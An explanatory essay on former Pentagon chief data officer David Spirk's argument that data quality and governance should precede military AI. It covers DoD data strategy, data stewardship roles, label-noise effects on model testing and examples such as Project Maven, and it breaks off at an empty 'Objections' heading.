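# David Spirk's argument that data quality and governance come before military AI

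## What did David Spirk argue, and how strong was the claim?

David Spirk is a former US Marine who was chief data officer of the US Department of Defense from June 2020 to March 2022. In speeches and interviews in that role, he argued that the department's prospects with artificial intelligence depended on its data, and that it had to organise, share and check that data far better. The department, often called the Pentagon, has also used the title Department of War since September 2025.

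A chief data officer (CDO) sets the rules for how an organisation collects, describes, shares and protects its data. When Spirk got the job, Vergun listed the duties in an article for the department's own news service as stronger data governance, a data strategy and a change of culture. Data governance here means a framework of rules and assigned roles that standardises how people handle data.

Data quality matters to AI because most current AI systems are built with machine learning, in which an algorithm fits a statistical model to many examples instead of programmers writing out the rules. If the examples are wrong, out of date or one-sided, the model will tend to reproduce those faults. A model that does well at first can also do badly later, when the incoming data no longer resemble the examples. Probasco (2024) describes a military case in *Building the Tech Coalition*. Soldiers of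 the Army's 18th Airborne Corps, working with software that picks out possible targets in imagery, noticed an algorithm getting worse as the weather changed and went back to the developers to improve it.

### Career and later employment

Spirk served in Afghanistan as a Marine Corps intelligence specialist. He later worked in the Office of the Director of National Intelligence and in an Air Force office for analytics and technology investment, according to Federal News Network. In May 2018, according to ExecutiveBiz's *Former DOD Chief Data Officer David Spirk Named Senior Counselor at Palantir*, he became the first chief data officer of US Special Operations Command, the headquarters for the military's special forces. FedScoop's *Dave Spirk named DOD chief data officer* reported that he started as the Pentagon's chief data officer on 22 June 2020.

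Michael Conlin was the Pentagon's chief data officer (CDO) before Spirk, according to GovCIO Media's *Defense CDO Promises Data Strategy This Month*, although several later accounts call Spirk the first. The office itself changed in 2020. Spirk told reporters in January 2022 that his superiors had asked him to "establish the CDO", move it out of the department's management office and turn it towards warfighting (Defense Writers Group, 2022).

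Spirk left in March 2022 because he had committed to two years and wanted to rejoin his family in Florida, according to Bloomberg's *Pentagon’s Outgoing Data Boss Warns of Quantum Cyber Threats*, which Bloomberg Law carried on 6 April.

For most of Spirk's tenure as chief data officer (CDO), the department had a separate body for AI, the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center (JAIC). In December 2021 Deputy Secretary of Defense Kathleen Hicks established a Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office (CDAO) to bring data and AI under one head. It began work on 1 February 2022 under the Department of Defense's *Initial Operating Capability of the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer* (2022). In the Department of Defense's *Memorandum on Role Clarity for the Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Officer*, Hicks transferred the CDO's staff to the new office, although the CDO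 kept a reporting line to the Secretary and Deputy Secretary. Spirk's office had written the assessment of a merger that Hicks requested, and he welcomed the result. The CDO post still exists, and in March 2026 the Pentagon gave it to Gavin Kliger, whose task is to oversee the adoption of AI, according to DefenseScoop (2026).

In June 2022 Spirk became an adviser to CalypsoAI, a company that tests machine-learning models before deployment. Later that year he joined the data-analysis company Palantir as a senior counselor. According to FedScoop's *Ex-DOD chief data officer David Spirk joins Palantir*, his role was to help the company grow its government and international business.

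Two of the platforms Spirk had praised in office ran on Palantir software. One was Army Vantage, which he commended in January 2022 for supporting leaders' decisions. Some weeks earlier, the Army had extended Palantir's contract for it by $116.3 million (Cooper, 2021). The other was the data platform of Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that applies AI to intelligence and targeting. Google withdrew from Maven in 2018, and Palantir became the main industry partner shortly afterwards, according to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, an analysis from the think tank CSIS. Spirk described the 18th Airborne Corps and its Scarlet Dragon exercises as a glimpse of future warfighting. Probasco identifies the software in those exercises as Maven Smart System, the Palantir-based platform, to which at least 21 companies contributed. A third platform he promoted, the Pentagon's central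 analytics system Advana, was by his own description built from many off-the-shelf tools. The Palantir connection is relevant to judging his enthusiasm for particular platforms, but it is not evidence about his motives and has little bearing on whether he was right about data.

### The statements in order

Spirk's first notable statement was also his most absolute. In September 2020, at a Washington conference of AFCEA, an association for military communications and electronics, he said that all the department's collecting, curating and storing of data was "ultimately about making data that's available for machine-learning application — full stop". GovCIO Media reported that he then added a qualification, that people should work with that purpose in mind "even if we're not using it initially for that end". He was therefore saying that data should be prepared as if a model will one day learn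 from it, not that any AI system should be held back. In a radio interview twelve weeks into the job, he was more practical and advised leaders to set goals for some "quick wins", which he said would lead them to the right data.

By 28 October AI was less prominent in Spirk's argument. He was presenting the department's new data strategy to the National Defense Industrial Association, and he described it as a strategy "for warfighters and decision makers", according to Lopez, in *Warfighters, Decision-Makers at Center of DOD Data Strategy*. He would measure success by "a recognizably faster warfighting operation tempo". Speed is an odd test for an advocate of data quality, since a force can also speed up on bad data, at least until the errors cause problems. The emphasis on warfighting came partly from Dana Deasy, the department's chief information officer at the time. MeriTalk quotes Spirk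 as saying that Deasy had given him clear guidance to begin with data for joint warfighting.

In March 2021, Spirk told a digital government summit that the strategy depended on four capabilities (architecture, standards, governance, and talent and culture) and that he was spending most of his time on the last, according to Vergun (2021), *Official Explains DOD Data Strategy*. He wanted staff to be literate enough in data to understand why the principles mattered, rather than just obey a list of standards. He also mentioned a dashboard for grading data, which was still being designed. Vergun paraphrases him as saying that using even 40% of the data is better than using none, though the department should aim higher.

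Spirk made the argument most fully on 5 January 2022, when he spoke to reporters of the Defense Writers Group. Julian Barnes of *The New York Times* asked whether China, with its larger population and its hold over private companies, had a lasting advantage in data. Spirk did not think so. He recalled that one of the department's senior leaders had asked him about quantity about six months earlier. He had told the leaders that they were "righteously making a transition to a conversation about data quality" and about delivering data in a repeatable, testable way. He also quoted a saying from his team, "machine learning isn't magic", and explained that it depends on good data management. With workflows that people could test, repeat and trust, he said, the department would know "when our models can be leveraged, when they can't, when they're becoming non-performing".

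Spirk's most specific statement about AI concerned data workflows, the routes by which data travel from a sensor or a record to the model and on to the person who uses the output. If the route is the same each time and someone can test each step, people can notice a drop in performance and trace its cause. The soldiers in Probasco's account noticed the trouble with the weather themselves, but Spirk wanted a process that would reveal such trouble. On this view, data management continues after the training data are ready, for as long as the model is in use.

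As he was leaving in March 2022, Spirk again stressed the need for speed. In the interview reported in DefenseScoop's *David Spirk, DOD chief data officer, to depart*, he said that competitors understood these technologies and that the United States would "fall off pace" unless it kept moving towards the open data architecture in the data decrees, five rules that Hicks had signed in May 2021. He also opposed a single data standard for the whole department, arguing that industry does not work that way and that the department would lose flexibility.

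Spirk said very little about responsible AI in his own words. In March 2021 he listed data ethics and data for AI training among the strategy's principles, but Vergun's article records no elaboration of either. In January 2022 he said that China could exploit data on its own citizens in ways contrary to American values, which is a point about surveillance and not about how a model behaves in combat. He came closest after leaving office, when CalypsoAI (2022) announced his appointment and quoted him as saying that modern defence strategies depend on fielding "secure, effective AI models". He also held a talk with the company's chief executive, titled *Responsible AI Conversations*, on how the United States could keep its competitive advantage. Both the quotation and the talk come from a company that sold AI testing and had him as an adviser. Sound data governance may well make military AI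 more responsible, but he did not argue this at any length, and the view is an inference from official documents and the logic of his position.

### Strict and gradual readings

"Data before AI" can mean two things. On a strict reading, the department must fix its data before it uses AI. On a gradual reading, data work takes priority for money and attention, but the department uses AI systems at the same time and learns from them which data to fix next.

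The strict reading has some support in Spirk's words, including the "full stop" of 2020. In January 2022 he called the data layer "the most important part to get right" for joint all-domain command and control, the Pentagon's plan to connect sensors and weapons across the services. He also rejected closed systems, which other software cannot query, and said that products that did not meet the open standard would have no place in government. That demand is a condition of entry, but it concerns a product's interfaces, and a system could satisfy it and still carry poor data.

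Spirk's actions at the time count against the strict reading, because his office did not wait for clean data. Hicks's initiative for AI and data in the combatant commands, the headquarters that direct US forces by region or function, put the Maven and Advana platforms into all 11 of them, with five data specialists for each. Spirk summarised her instruction as "get those platforms into the system today" and establish a "campaign of learning". His deputy and a JAIC team spent two days at each command asking which decisions its staff wanted to make. As people used the platforms they ran into obstacles, often rules against sharing, and Spirk could then write policy to remove them. He told reporters that an operations centre in Afghanistan had already used Maven's platforms in this way. Maven's platform also carried algorithms that help soldiers find targets, and Spirk praised the 18th Airborne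 Corps for using it to speed up targeting. This weakens the objection that installing data platforms was itself part of repairing the data.

Spirk's denial of a "data religion" supports the same reading. Barnes had asked for examples of data improving decisions, and Spirk answered that the aim was "generating outcomes" and that his team would not merely build "a data governance mechanism". In his best example, which involved no AI as he told it, an Army special operations aviation unit saved $50 million and improved readiness by replacing engine parts according to live engine data. The unit had previously relied on flight hours that people typed into a disconnected system.

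The 40% remark is weaker evidence than it looks. It is known only from Vergun's paraphrase, and it concerns how much of its data the department uses, not how much of that data is correct. Still, Spirk probably would not have made the remark if he believed in waiting.

His warning about tools adds a second prerequisite, skilled people, and does not fit neatly under either reading. He said in January 2022 that vendors brought the department "fantastic things", but that if it chased software and neglected fluency in data, nobody would understand the opportunity in front of them. Nextgov's *Defense Official* carried this warning in its headline. It would apply even if the data were perfect. Yet he did not conclude that the tools should wait, and the commands got the platforms and the specialists at the same time.

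The gradual reading is therefore the right one, and it is a more modest claim than the slogan. It is also harder to test, because Spirk set no level of quality that data must reach before a commander relies on a model. His safeguard was a workflow that would show when a model was failing. In January 2022, however, he described such workflows as something the department had yet to develop, while the platforms were already being deployed.

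### Others who held the view

At the September 2020 conference, the chief data officers of the Army and the Air Force, like Spirk, listed quality data for AI among their priorities. In the same session, the Army's chief data officer, Greg Garcia, described Prometheus, a machine-learning system that turns satellite data into targeting data. Deasy had told reporters in July 2020 that data policies and standards alone could not improve data quality, according to Munoz's *Pentagon moving out on data management initiatives, says CIO Deasy*.

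Craig Martell, who came from the ride-hailing company Lyft to lead the CDAO in June 2022, made the most similar argument, but a stricter one. In December, he told a conference in Texas that a foundation of "really high-quality data" had to come first. Defense News reported that his office had originally expected to produce modelling tools, but had since decided that its job was to "get the data right" and put a strong layer of analytics on top. He thought most people who asked for AI really wanted a good dashboard showing where their things were. In Nextgov's *DOD's new data king is skeptical of AI ‘pixie dust’*, he described the foundation as "quality data, accessible, clean, regularly updated and with a notion of ownership".

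Unlike Spirk, Martell also set a standard for the models themselves. In Bloomberg's *Pentagon’s New AI Chief Vows to Crack ‘Bureaucratic Inertia’ on Tech Advances* (2022), he said that "responsible AI" had drawn him to the job, that humans should be in the loop whenever lives are at stake, and that machines should be 99.999% correct before anyone deployed them. Even so, his office did not stop the AI work already under way. The Government Accountability Office, Congress's auditor, had counted more than 685 AI projects in the department in early 2021, some of them tied to major weapons.

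Martell acknowledged that recording good data can mean extra work for soldiers in the field. The Pentagon's inspector general had found that the failure to log weapons shipments to Ukraine in Advana was making the aid harder to monitor, but logging them added work for soldiers who were trying to get ammunition to the front quickly. Martell proposed settling such trade-offs now, before what he called the "next Ukraine".

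## What makes military data trustworthy, and who is responsible for it?

The data rules of Spirk's tenure apply from the moment a soldier or mechanic makes an entry, which is also when the extra work that concerned Martell begins. Most of the rules come from the DoD Data Strategy of October 2020 and Hicks's memorandum of May 2021, which contains the data decrees. According to the strategy, commanders often could not get data they trusted, and people were filling the gaps between systems by hand, which added delays and errors.

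The strategy set seven goals for data, which the department shortens to VAULTIS. People should be able to find data (visible), retrieve it (accessible), know what it describes and when it applies (understandable), connect related records (linked), and rely on it for decisions (trustworthy). Everyone who exchanges data should give it the same meaning (interoperable), and it should be protected against unauthorised use or tampering (secure). Most of these terms predate Spirk's tenure. *DoDI 8320.07* (2015), a Department of Defense instruction on sharing data, already used all of them except "linked" and "secure".

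### The path of one record

Suppose a mechanic replaces a worn part in a helicopter engine and enters the change in a maintenance system. Under the strategy, the system should capture the entry electronically and immediately tag, store and catalogue it, with as little human effort as possible, because manual steps can introduce mistakes. A tag is metadata, or data about the entry, and might give its owner, its classification and any limits on its use.

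The tag should also carry the entry's history. The Department of the Air Force (2026) defines three terms for describing that history in its data strategy, which still follows VAULTIS. Provenance is where the data came from, lineage is the route it took and every change along the way, and pedigree is a judgement of how good that origin and route are. If another program converts the engine's flight hours into an estimate of remaining life, the lineage should record the conversion. An analyst who doubts the estimate can then trace it back to the mechanic's entry.

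Next, other people have to be able to find the data. The department planned a federated data catalog, a set of linked indexes that show what data exists, where it is and how to get it, while the data stays with its owners. Spirk told the Defense Writers Group that Advana's catalog would be the hub, and that the department did not need to hold all its data in one place as long as it knew what it had. But a catalog's usefulness depends on how well the data is tagged, and the Air Force admitted in its 2026 strategy that poor tagging and cataloging had left most of its data undiscoverable.

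Software can also check the entry before passing it on. A validation check tests whether a value has the right length and format and falls within an allowed range, so it could reject a part number with a missing digit. The DoW Inspector General's *Audit of Interface Controls Over the DoW’s Advancing Analytics Repository* (2026) found that the CDAO ran such checks on financial data entering Advana but had no general checks for the other 387 systems that fed it. Users of the three systems the auditors examined closely had written their own checks.

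The strategy called for globally unique identifiers to link the entry to others. A program can join the engine's maintenance, supply and flight records if all three systems use the same identifier for it, but if one system drops a leading zero, the program may treat one engine as two.

Finally, the system releases the data through an application programming interface (API), a documented way for one program to request data from another. A planner's software could retrieve a list of every engine due for overhaul without anyone exporting a spreadsheet. If that list is combined with other data, the result counts as new data and needs its own tags.

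### What "trustworthy" means

The department defined data as trustworthy if its users can be confident in every aspect of it when they make decisions. This definition depends on the user's state of mind, and people can be confident in data that is wrong. The harm the strategy mentions under this goal is that leaders who lack confidence may decide late or not at all. Under another goal, "understandable", it warns of the opposite danger, that people who interpret data without context could cause deaths.

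The strategy gave five objectives by which the department would recognise progress towards trustworthy data:

- The department supports its budget requests with data and with "learning agendas", plans for gathering evidence that the strategy ties to a 2018 law on evidence-based policymaking.
- Metadata on protection, lineage and pedigree stays attached to data throughout its life.
- The department uses quality-management techniques to measure and improve its data.
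- It practises master data management, which means keeping one agreed version of core facts, such as the list of aircraft, for business, intelligence and warfighting.
- It tags and maintains its data and records according to its own policies.

The first objective is about using data in budgeting. The second matters most for Spirk's claim about AI, because without lineage people would struggle to find out why a model had begun to fail. Only the third is directly about whether data is correct, and it has no target. The department left the measures to its components (the services, commands and agencies), which were to write implementation plans using common metrics from a council of chief data officers.

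### Stewards, custodians and functional data managers

The strategy divides responsibility for data among three roles. Data stewards set policy on access, use, protection, quality and dissemination. Data custodians enforce that policy and promote the value of data. Functional data managers carry out the policy and manage data quality day to day.

For the engine record, a steward might require a serial number for every part change. A custodian would make sure units and their systems complied. A functional data manager would notice that one squadron had left the field blank for a week and get it filled in. Enforcing a policy and carrying it out are similar tasks, and the strategy does little to distinguish them.

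In its reply to the inspector general, the department said that Advana sorts its data into more than 2,000 categories and that the stewards of each category also control who can use the data in it.

The mechanic, who knows whether the part went into the engine, has none of these roles. A functional data manager can easily spot an empty field but often can't tell when an entry is false. The strategy relies mainly on automation to fix this, which works better for engine sensors than for a mechanic's judgement about wear.

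Responsibilities can also go unmet when data moves between organisations. The agreements governing transfers into Advana require the CDAO to verify that data arrives complete and accurate, and to tell the source system's owner about errors. The owner then corrects the format and resends the data. The DoW Inspector General found that Advana generated error messages but did not send them to owners automatically. Owners had to sign up for the messages, but the CDAO had not actively told them this, and at least one system received no notices.

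### When two systems disagree

An authoritative data source is one that the Department of Defense has officially designated as the source to rely on for a given kind of data. The 2015 instruction already required organisations to designate and register such sources and to use them as far as possible. The department's *Data Quality* page, which advises organisations preparing for AI, now refers them to interim guidance on designating an authoritative data *set*. The smaller unit makes sense because a maintenance system may hold the best record of installed parts but a poor record of warehouse stock.

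In June 2024 the Army's chief information officer, Leonel Garciga, signed a memo on who designates authoritative data. According to ExecutiveGov's summary, functional data managers and stewards identify the authoritative data sets in their field, approve them and register them in the Army's central catalog. The managers then keep the data sets' descriptions current, unless a steward or a more senior data officer exempts them.

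Suppose the maintenance system shows the new part in the engine while the supply system shows it still on a shelf. If the maintenance data is authoritative for installed parts, a planner should rely on it for now and use the lineage of both entries to find which is out of date. Someone has to correct the error in the system where it arose, because the next transfer would overwrite a correction made only in a copy. This procedure follows from the rules on designation and lineage, although neither the strategy nor Hicks's memorandum contains it.

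If two organisations both claim to hold the authoritative version, the strategy generally calls for settling the dispute at the lowest possible level. The council of chief data officers, which Spirk chaired, handled problems that affected the whole department. Designating a source as authoritative establishes which one people should use, but does not make it correct. A mistake in an authoritative source can do more damage than one elsewhere, because everyone who uses the designated source will copy it.

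### The quality dashboard

The dashboard Spirk mentioned in March 2021 was a project with the Pentagon's finance office. Vergun reported that it would grade data green, yellow or red for completeness and consistency, but gave no cut-offs for the colours. The aim was for the department to grade itself as it moved towards predictive decisions and eventually "prescriptive" ones, in which software recommends an action.

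Grading each system separately can miss a problem that appears only when someone joins the data. Suppose five linked systems each hold 95% of the entries needed, and a gap in one system is independent of gaps in the others. Only about 77% of the joined records (0.95 to the fifth power) would have all five entries, even though every system might be graded green. For 95% of the joined records to be complete, each system would need about 99% of its entries.

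Gaps in the five systems probably tend to occur together. If the same engines were missing from every system, 95% of joined records would be complete, and if the gaps never overlapped, 75% would be. A unit with a bad network connection is likely to miss entries in several systems at once, which pushes the figure towards 95%. But the incomplete records would then come mostly from deployed units, whose readiness a commander most needs to know.

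Complete and consistent data can still be inaccurate. If the mechanic types 1,200 flight hours for an engine that has flown 2,100, the entry is complete, and any systems that copy it will agree. To find the mistake, someone has to check the entry against an independent source, such as the engine's sensors or a physical inspection. Suppose each system has 95% of its entries, 95% of those are correct, and gaps and errors are all independent. Only about 60% of joined records would then be complete and correct, but the dashboard would look the same as before.

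One colour also cannot suit every use. The strategy recognised that people often use data for purposes other than its original one. An entry that arrives two days late may be good enough for ordering parts but useless for deciding which helicopters can fly tonight.

### The five data decrees

Spirk described the coming decrees in April 2021 as a line drawn under past practice, with the motto "no new bad", according to Nextgov's *Pentagon’s New Leadership Accelerating Data-Centric Efforts* (2021). The department would live with many of its old closed systems for a while but would stop adding to them. This matched the strategy, under which many older systems were too expensive to fix and all future ones had to be able to exchange data. Hicks issued the decrees on 5 May in the Department of Defense's *Creating Data Advantage* (2021). In paraphrase, they tell the department to:

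1. Share data and secure the rights to use it as widely as possible, because all of it belongs to the whole department.
2. Publish data assets in the federated catalog, together with common specifications for their interfaces.
3. Use automated interfaces that outside systems can reach and machines can read, built on industry-standard, non-proprietary and preferably open-source technology.
4. Store data so that it does not depend on particular hardware or software.
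5. Follow industry best practice for authentication, access management, encryption, monitoring and protection.

The decrees cover access, interfaces, storage and security, but none sets a rule for accuracy. The mechanic's false entry could comply with all five. The fifth helps a little by protecting correct entries from tampering. Sharing may also help, because more users will notice more mistakes, provided they can report them to someone who can fix them. Elsewhere in the memorandum, Hicks did repeat the goal of trustworthy data and called for Advana to supply senior leaders with a "single source of truth."

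Under the memorandum, Spirk, as CDO, could also issue policy on data sharing, architecture, management and the data workforce, and he had a right of access to all the department's data. He oversaw the strategy. He could "facilitate the adjudication" of disputes over sharing or access, but this is weaker than a power to decide them and does not cover disputes over which figure is right. Anyone who wanted to use a data platform other than Advana for senior leaders' decisions needed approval from him and from the component's CDO.

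As chief data officer, Spirk had no direct control of money. The 2020 strategy said the chief information officer was to use powers over technology investment and budget certification to promote compliance with the chief data officer's guidance. It also planned to make compliance with data policy a condition for permission to operate a system.

### Open interfaces without a single standard

Spirk wanted every system to have an open interface, but he did not want them all to organise their data in the same way. An interface standard governs how programs request and send data. A common data model fixes the names of the data fields, their units and how they relate to each other. He told an April 2021 conference that he did not want one "data standard to rule them all". Nextgov reported his view that the department had built up 40 or 50 years of "data debt" by trying to fit everything into one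 model, and that such a model would always lag behind industry and tie the department to particular vendors.

Spirk's best evidence for open interfaces came from an exercise in a series led by US Northern Command. Staff combined live readiness data from Advana with threat warnings from a second platform and chose among possible responses in minutes. He said the same work would normally take hours or days. They could do this because data flowed both ways between the two platforms. Kenney (2023) reports that Spirk, by then at Palantir, also partly credited the decrees with a rise in partnerships between technology companies.

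Spirk's objection to a single model is sound if the model is purely military, because few companies would build for it and each change would need agreement across a huge organisation. But he went too far in saying that a common standard will "always" lock the department in. A standard can be public and free for anyone to use, and the third decree itself depends on such standards.

Open interfaces also require someone to translate between the systems' definitions. If one service counts a helicopter as available when it is due for inspection tomorrow and another does not, an interface will transmit both totals correctly, but their sum will be misleading. Translating directly between every pair of five systems takes ten sets of rules, while a common model takes five, one for each system. For the 437 systems that feed Advana, a common model would take 437 sets and direct translation between all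 pairs more than 95,000, although few of those pairs would ever need to exchange data.

According to the inspector general, Advana avoids much of this in practice by converting incoming data into a universal format. The platform that Spirk promoted therefore performs some of the functions of a common model, but it does so centrally, after the data has left its source.

The strategy also supported shared definitions more than his speeches did. It called for a "family of standards", a common syntax for data of the same type, a department-wide data dictionary and quick translation between different formats. The department has since moved further toward shared definitions. The CDAO's *Data Quality Priorities & Needs*, a set of slides for industry on its plans for the 2023 fiscal year, kept the motto "no new bad" but asked companies to adopt a common vocabulary, common formats and unique identifiers,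 and to publish measurements of their data's quality. Guidance on interfaces from the Department of Defense (2025) includes both a common data model and open standards among its design principles. The Air Force now plans a common ontology, a formal scheme of concepts and the relations between them, while leaving each part of the service free to choose its own infrastructure. This keeps the flexibility Spirk wanted and addresses the differences in meaning that open interfaces leave unresolved.

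## Does better data make military AI more reliable and responsible?

Spirk never set out in full how well-governed data would lead to better military AI. From his remark that "machine learning isn't magic" and from official documents of the time, one can reconstruct an argument in four steps:

1. Machine-learning models get their behaviour from data, so faults in the data become faults in the model.
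2. Testers also need sound data, or they cannot tell a good model from a bad one.
3. Commanders should rely only on models that have passed tests for the task at hand.
4. The department therefore needs data governance if its AI is to be reliable and responsible.

The evidence on training and testing is strong, but Spirk's conclusion that data quality and governance come before military AI is less certain, because a small team can sometimes build a good dataset without department-wide rules.

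### Training data can be correct and still unsuitable

A label is the answer a person attaches to a training example, such as "building" or "T-72 tank". According to CSIS's 2023 guide *Six Questions Every DOD AI and Autonomy Program Manager*, a model that recognises objects in satellite images needs tens of thousands of labelled images for each kind of object. Project Maven had 400 labellers working eight-hour shifts, and a former official said that no other programme in the Department of Defense came close to that scale.

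Maven's images came largely from Africa and the Middle East. Another former official told CSIS that the data suited deserts under a clear sky and a high sun, but that performance dropped in snow. The labels may all have been correct. CSIS also describes a University of Washington classifier meant to tell wolves from huskies. Its training images were correctly labeled, but every wolf stood in snow and no husky did, so the classifier learned to detect snow.

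The Department of Defense partly allowed for this in its 2020 data strategy, with a principle that data should be "fit for purpose", meaning that people can readily find it and understand it in the context of its intended use. If images are tagged by place, season and sensor, a developer can see before deployment that a dataset has no images of snow. The developer still has to realise that snow matters, and someone has to collect the missing images. CSIS points out that some kinds of data become available only once a war has begun.

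CSIS counts data as one of six things an AI programme needs, along with a clear mission, computing infrastructure, technical talent, feedback from users and a budget. Most military models need good data, but good data alone is not enough for any of them.

### Wrong labels in a test

In a simple test, software counts how many of the model's answers match the labels. Suppose there are two possible answers, "vehicle" and "no vehicle", and 10% of the test labels are wrong at random. A perfect model will disagree with every wrong label and score 90%. A model that is right 95% of the time matches the label when both are right (0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855) and when both are wrong (0.05 × 0.10 = 0.005), so it scores 86%. If *a* is the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of wrong labels, then:

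score = *a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*

Both models score below their true accuracy, and the measured gap between them shrinks from five points to four. Testers who know the label error rate, *e*, can calculate the true accuracy as (score − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*). But finding the error rate is itself data-quality work, because experts have to recheck a sample of the labels.

The higher the standard, the harder it is to test whether a model meets it. On this test, a model that met Martell's standard of 99.999% accuracy would score 89.9992%, while a perfect model would score 90%. Even if every label were correct, a model would have to get about 300,000 cases in a row right for testers to be 95% confident that it met the standard.

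Random labelling errors in a test tend to leave the better model ahead, but errors with a pattern can reverse the order. Suppose labellers always mark a certain kind of bus as a military truck, and these buses appear in 10% of the test images. A model that has learned the same mistake could score 100%, while one that is right about every image would score 90%. This is a particular risk when the training and test labels come from the same people or the same old database. The wolf classifier would also have done well on more photographs of the same sort. CSIS warns that a model can appear more than 99.9% accurate on a badly designed test and still have this kind of weakness.

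### Noticing that a model has got worse

Spirk wanted data workflows that would show when a model was failing in service. For this, testers need recent examples from the place where soldiers are using the model, and someone has to establish the right answer for each. A test set from before deployment can't show the decline. Its examples stay the same while conditions change, so the desert model would keep scoring well on desert images all winter.

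Software can give some warning without labels by flagging that incoming images look different from the training images or that the model's confidence has fallen. But these signals don't show whether the model is accurate, because it may cope well with new conditions or be wrong with high confidence.

The new labels also have to be as accurate as the old ones. Suppose staff label in a hurry and the share of wrong labels rises from 5% to 10%. The measured accuracy of a model that is right 95% of the time then falls from 90.5% to 86%, although the model has not changed, and its users might withdraw it unnecessarily.

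In a memo on responsible AI that Hicks signed on 26 May, the Department of Defense (2021) called for real-time monitoring, measures of an algorithm's confidence and user feedback. Of these, user feedback comes closest to a fresh label, but users report only the errors they notice. A mechanic can check an engine by opening it, but after an air strike it may be impossible to check what the building was.

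Commanders should demand more testing when an error would do more harm. CSIS describes how the satellite company Maxar uses image recognition to pick out the pictures its analysts should look at first. People double-check the results, or the company keeps the model away from critical work, so an unreliable model can still save time. The rule that commanders should rely only on tested models is much more compelling for targeting, where nobody can reverse a mistake.

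### The 160th regiment's engines

Spirk's main practical example came from the 160th Special Operations Aviation Regiment, an Army helicopter unit, where live engine data replaced hand-entered flight hours. In the transcript of the Defense Writers Group's *Cyber Media Forum* (2022), he said "we found the ability to save $50 million", but it is unclear whether the regiment had already saved the money or only expected to. The example is as much about a better kind of data as about cleaner data, since flight hours are only a rough guide to wear even when people enter them correctly.

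Other accounts confirm the work but not the $50 million. The most detailed is *The Power of Data Analytics in Aviation Sustainment*, by Slusser, a maintenance officer at the Army's special operations aviation command. The regiment set up its digital maintenance system in 2011 to find out what it cost to fly a helicopter, because different people gave different answers. Staff analysed the data and noticed that mechanics were mostly at work while the helicopters were in the air, so they moved the maintenance hours, a change that didn't require AI.

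The data also showed that one type of engine was the biggest source of costs, maintenance work and mission problems in the MH-60M fleet. The JAIC's predictive maintenance project therefore began with that engine's shutdowns during "hot starts". Carnegie Mellon University's *Machine Learning Identifies Precursors of Engine Failure* (2021) describes the resulting model, which looks for signs that an engine could fail within a few flight hours. The regiment maintained its helicopters so well that the records contained very few failures to learn from. The researchers worked around this partly by building the physics of the engine into their models.

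Wrong labels do far more damage when the event of interest is rare. Suppose 20 flights out of 10,000 come just before a failure, and 1% of the labels are wrong. About 100 healthy flights will then be labeled "failure", along with about 20 real cases. Measured against these labels, a perfect model would appear to catch only one failure in six.

Slusser reports that the most significant lesson of the work concerned "dirty data", his term for errors in the maintenance records. Many fault codes were too general or belonged to the wrong part of the aircraft. The regiment's developers wrote a language-processing tool that reads the free-text description of each fault and predicts the right group, then the specific code. The regiment used AI to repair its data, which reverses the order in the slogan "data before AI". Slusser gives no error rate for the tool. To know whether it helped, the regiment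 would have to compare a sample of the tool's corrections with the judgement of experienced mechanics.

The case is better evidence for good data than for department-wide governance. The regiment's system was nine years old when Spirk became the Pentagon's chief data officer. In Breaking Defense's *Fix It Before It Breaks*, a source at Special Operations Command gave the regiment's own team most of the credit, for taking ownership of its data and preparing it. Spirk became that command's chief data officer in 2018, which may be why he said "we".

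The regiment also had data engineers, software developers and maintenance experts working together on site. The case for governance is strongest for units without such a team, which would depend much more on shared rules and tools. Slusser thought the approach could spread because most of the regiment's data sources and tools were common to the whole Army. But when he wrote, the regiment was still working to bring the engine model into everyday use, so his account does not show how much the model itself improved readiness.

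### What data governance adds to the five ethical principles

The documents connect data with responsible AI more clearly than Spirk did. The 2020 strategy's principle on data ethics called for ethical use to be at the forefront of all plans for collecting, using and sharing data, and for the chief data officers of the services and agencies to promote it. In the principle on AI training, the department predicted that training datasets and models would become its most valuable digital assets, and it told its chief data officer to create a framework to govern them. The principle that data should be fit for purpose included minimising unintended bias.

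The lead on responsible AI belonged to the JAIC. Under the 2021 memo, Spirk's office was one of more than a dozen with a seat on the working council. In the same memo Hicks reaffirmed five ethical principles that the department had adopted in February 2020, before Spirk took office. In paraphrase, they are:

- Responsible: staff use appropriate judgement and care, and remain responsible for developing, deploying and using AI.
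- Equitable: the department takes deliberate steps to minimise unintended bias.
- Traceable: the relevant staff understand the technology, and its methods, data sources and documentation are open to audit.
- Reliable: each system has explicit, well-defined uses, and the department tests its safety, security and effectiveness in those uses throughout its life.
- Governable: the department designs systems that can detect and avoid unintended consequences, and that people can disengage or switch off if they misbehave.

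Data governance helps traceability the most, because the definition of traceability includes auditable data sources, and an auditor would use lineage records to trace them. It helps reliability through testing, for the reasons above.

For equity, the main benefit is that testers can break down a model's score. Suppose 90% of the test images come from one country, where the model is right 98% of the time, and 10% from another, where it is right 68% of the time. The overall score is a respectable 95%. Testers can find the weakness if the images are tagged by location, but will probably miss it otherwise. People still have to judge which differences are unacceptable.

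Good monitoring data can help people see that a system is not working as intended, which is part of governability. But switching it off depends on engineering and on someone having the authority and time to act.

Data governance helps least with human responsibility, as the American strike on a school in Minab, Iran, in early 2026 illustrates. According to a Bloomberg report summarised by the Russian newspaper Ведомости in *В США выявили цепочку ошибок, приведших к удару по школе в Иране* (2026), the strike killed more than 150 people, including 123 children, and a Pentagon inquiry attributed it to outdated intelligence, satellite images that had not been updated in time and excessive trust in AI. The first two causes are failures of data and support Spirk's position, but the third is a failure of judgement.

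Σγούρδου (2026), in *CNN*, a Greek summary of the broadcaster's reporting, reports that US military personnel had also ignored warnings about old entries in the database. If so, some people knew the data was stale, and others went ahead anyway. Better tagging might have made the warning harder to miss, but a rule that prevented strikes based on expired data would have done more. Orenstein (2026), in *When Intelligence Fails*, a legal analysis of the strike, argues that the law of armed conflict requires learning and reform after such a failure. That duty falls on commanders as well as on the people who maintain databases.

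After Spirk left, the Department of Defense made the connection between data and responsible AI explicit in its *Data, Analytics, and Artificial Intelligence Adoption Strategy* (2023). The strategy's "AI Hierarchy of Needs" is a pyramid with quality data at the bottom, analytics in the middle and responsible AI at the top. Data governance supports the lower two layers, while responsible AI has its own requirement for testing and evaluation. The pyramid represents the relationship fairly, although the department has since redefined responsible AI in its 2026 AI strategy.

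### Objections

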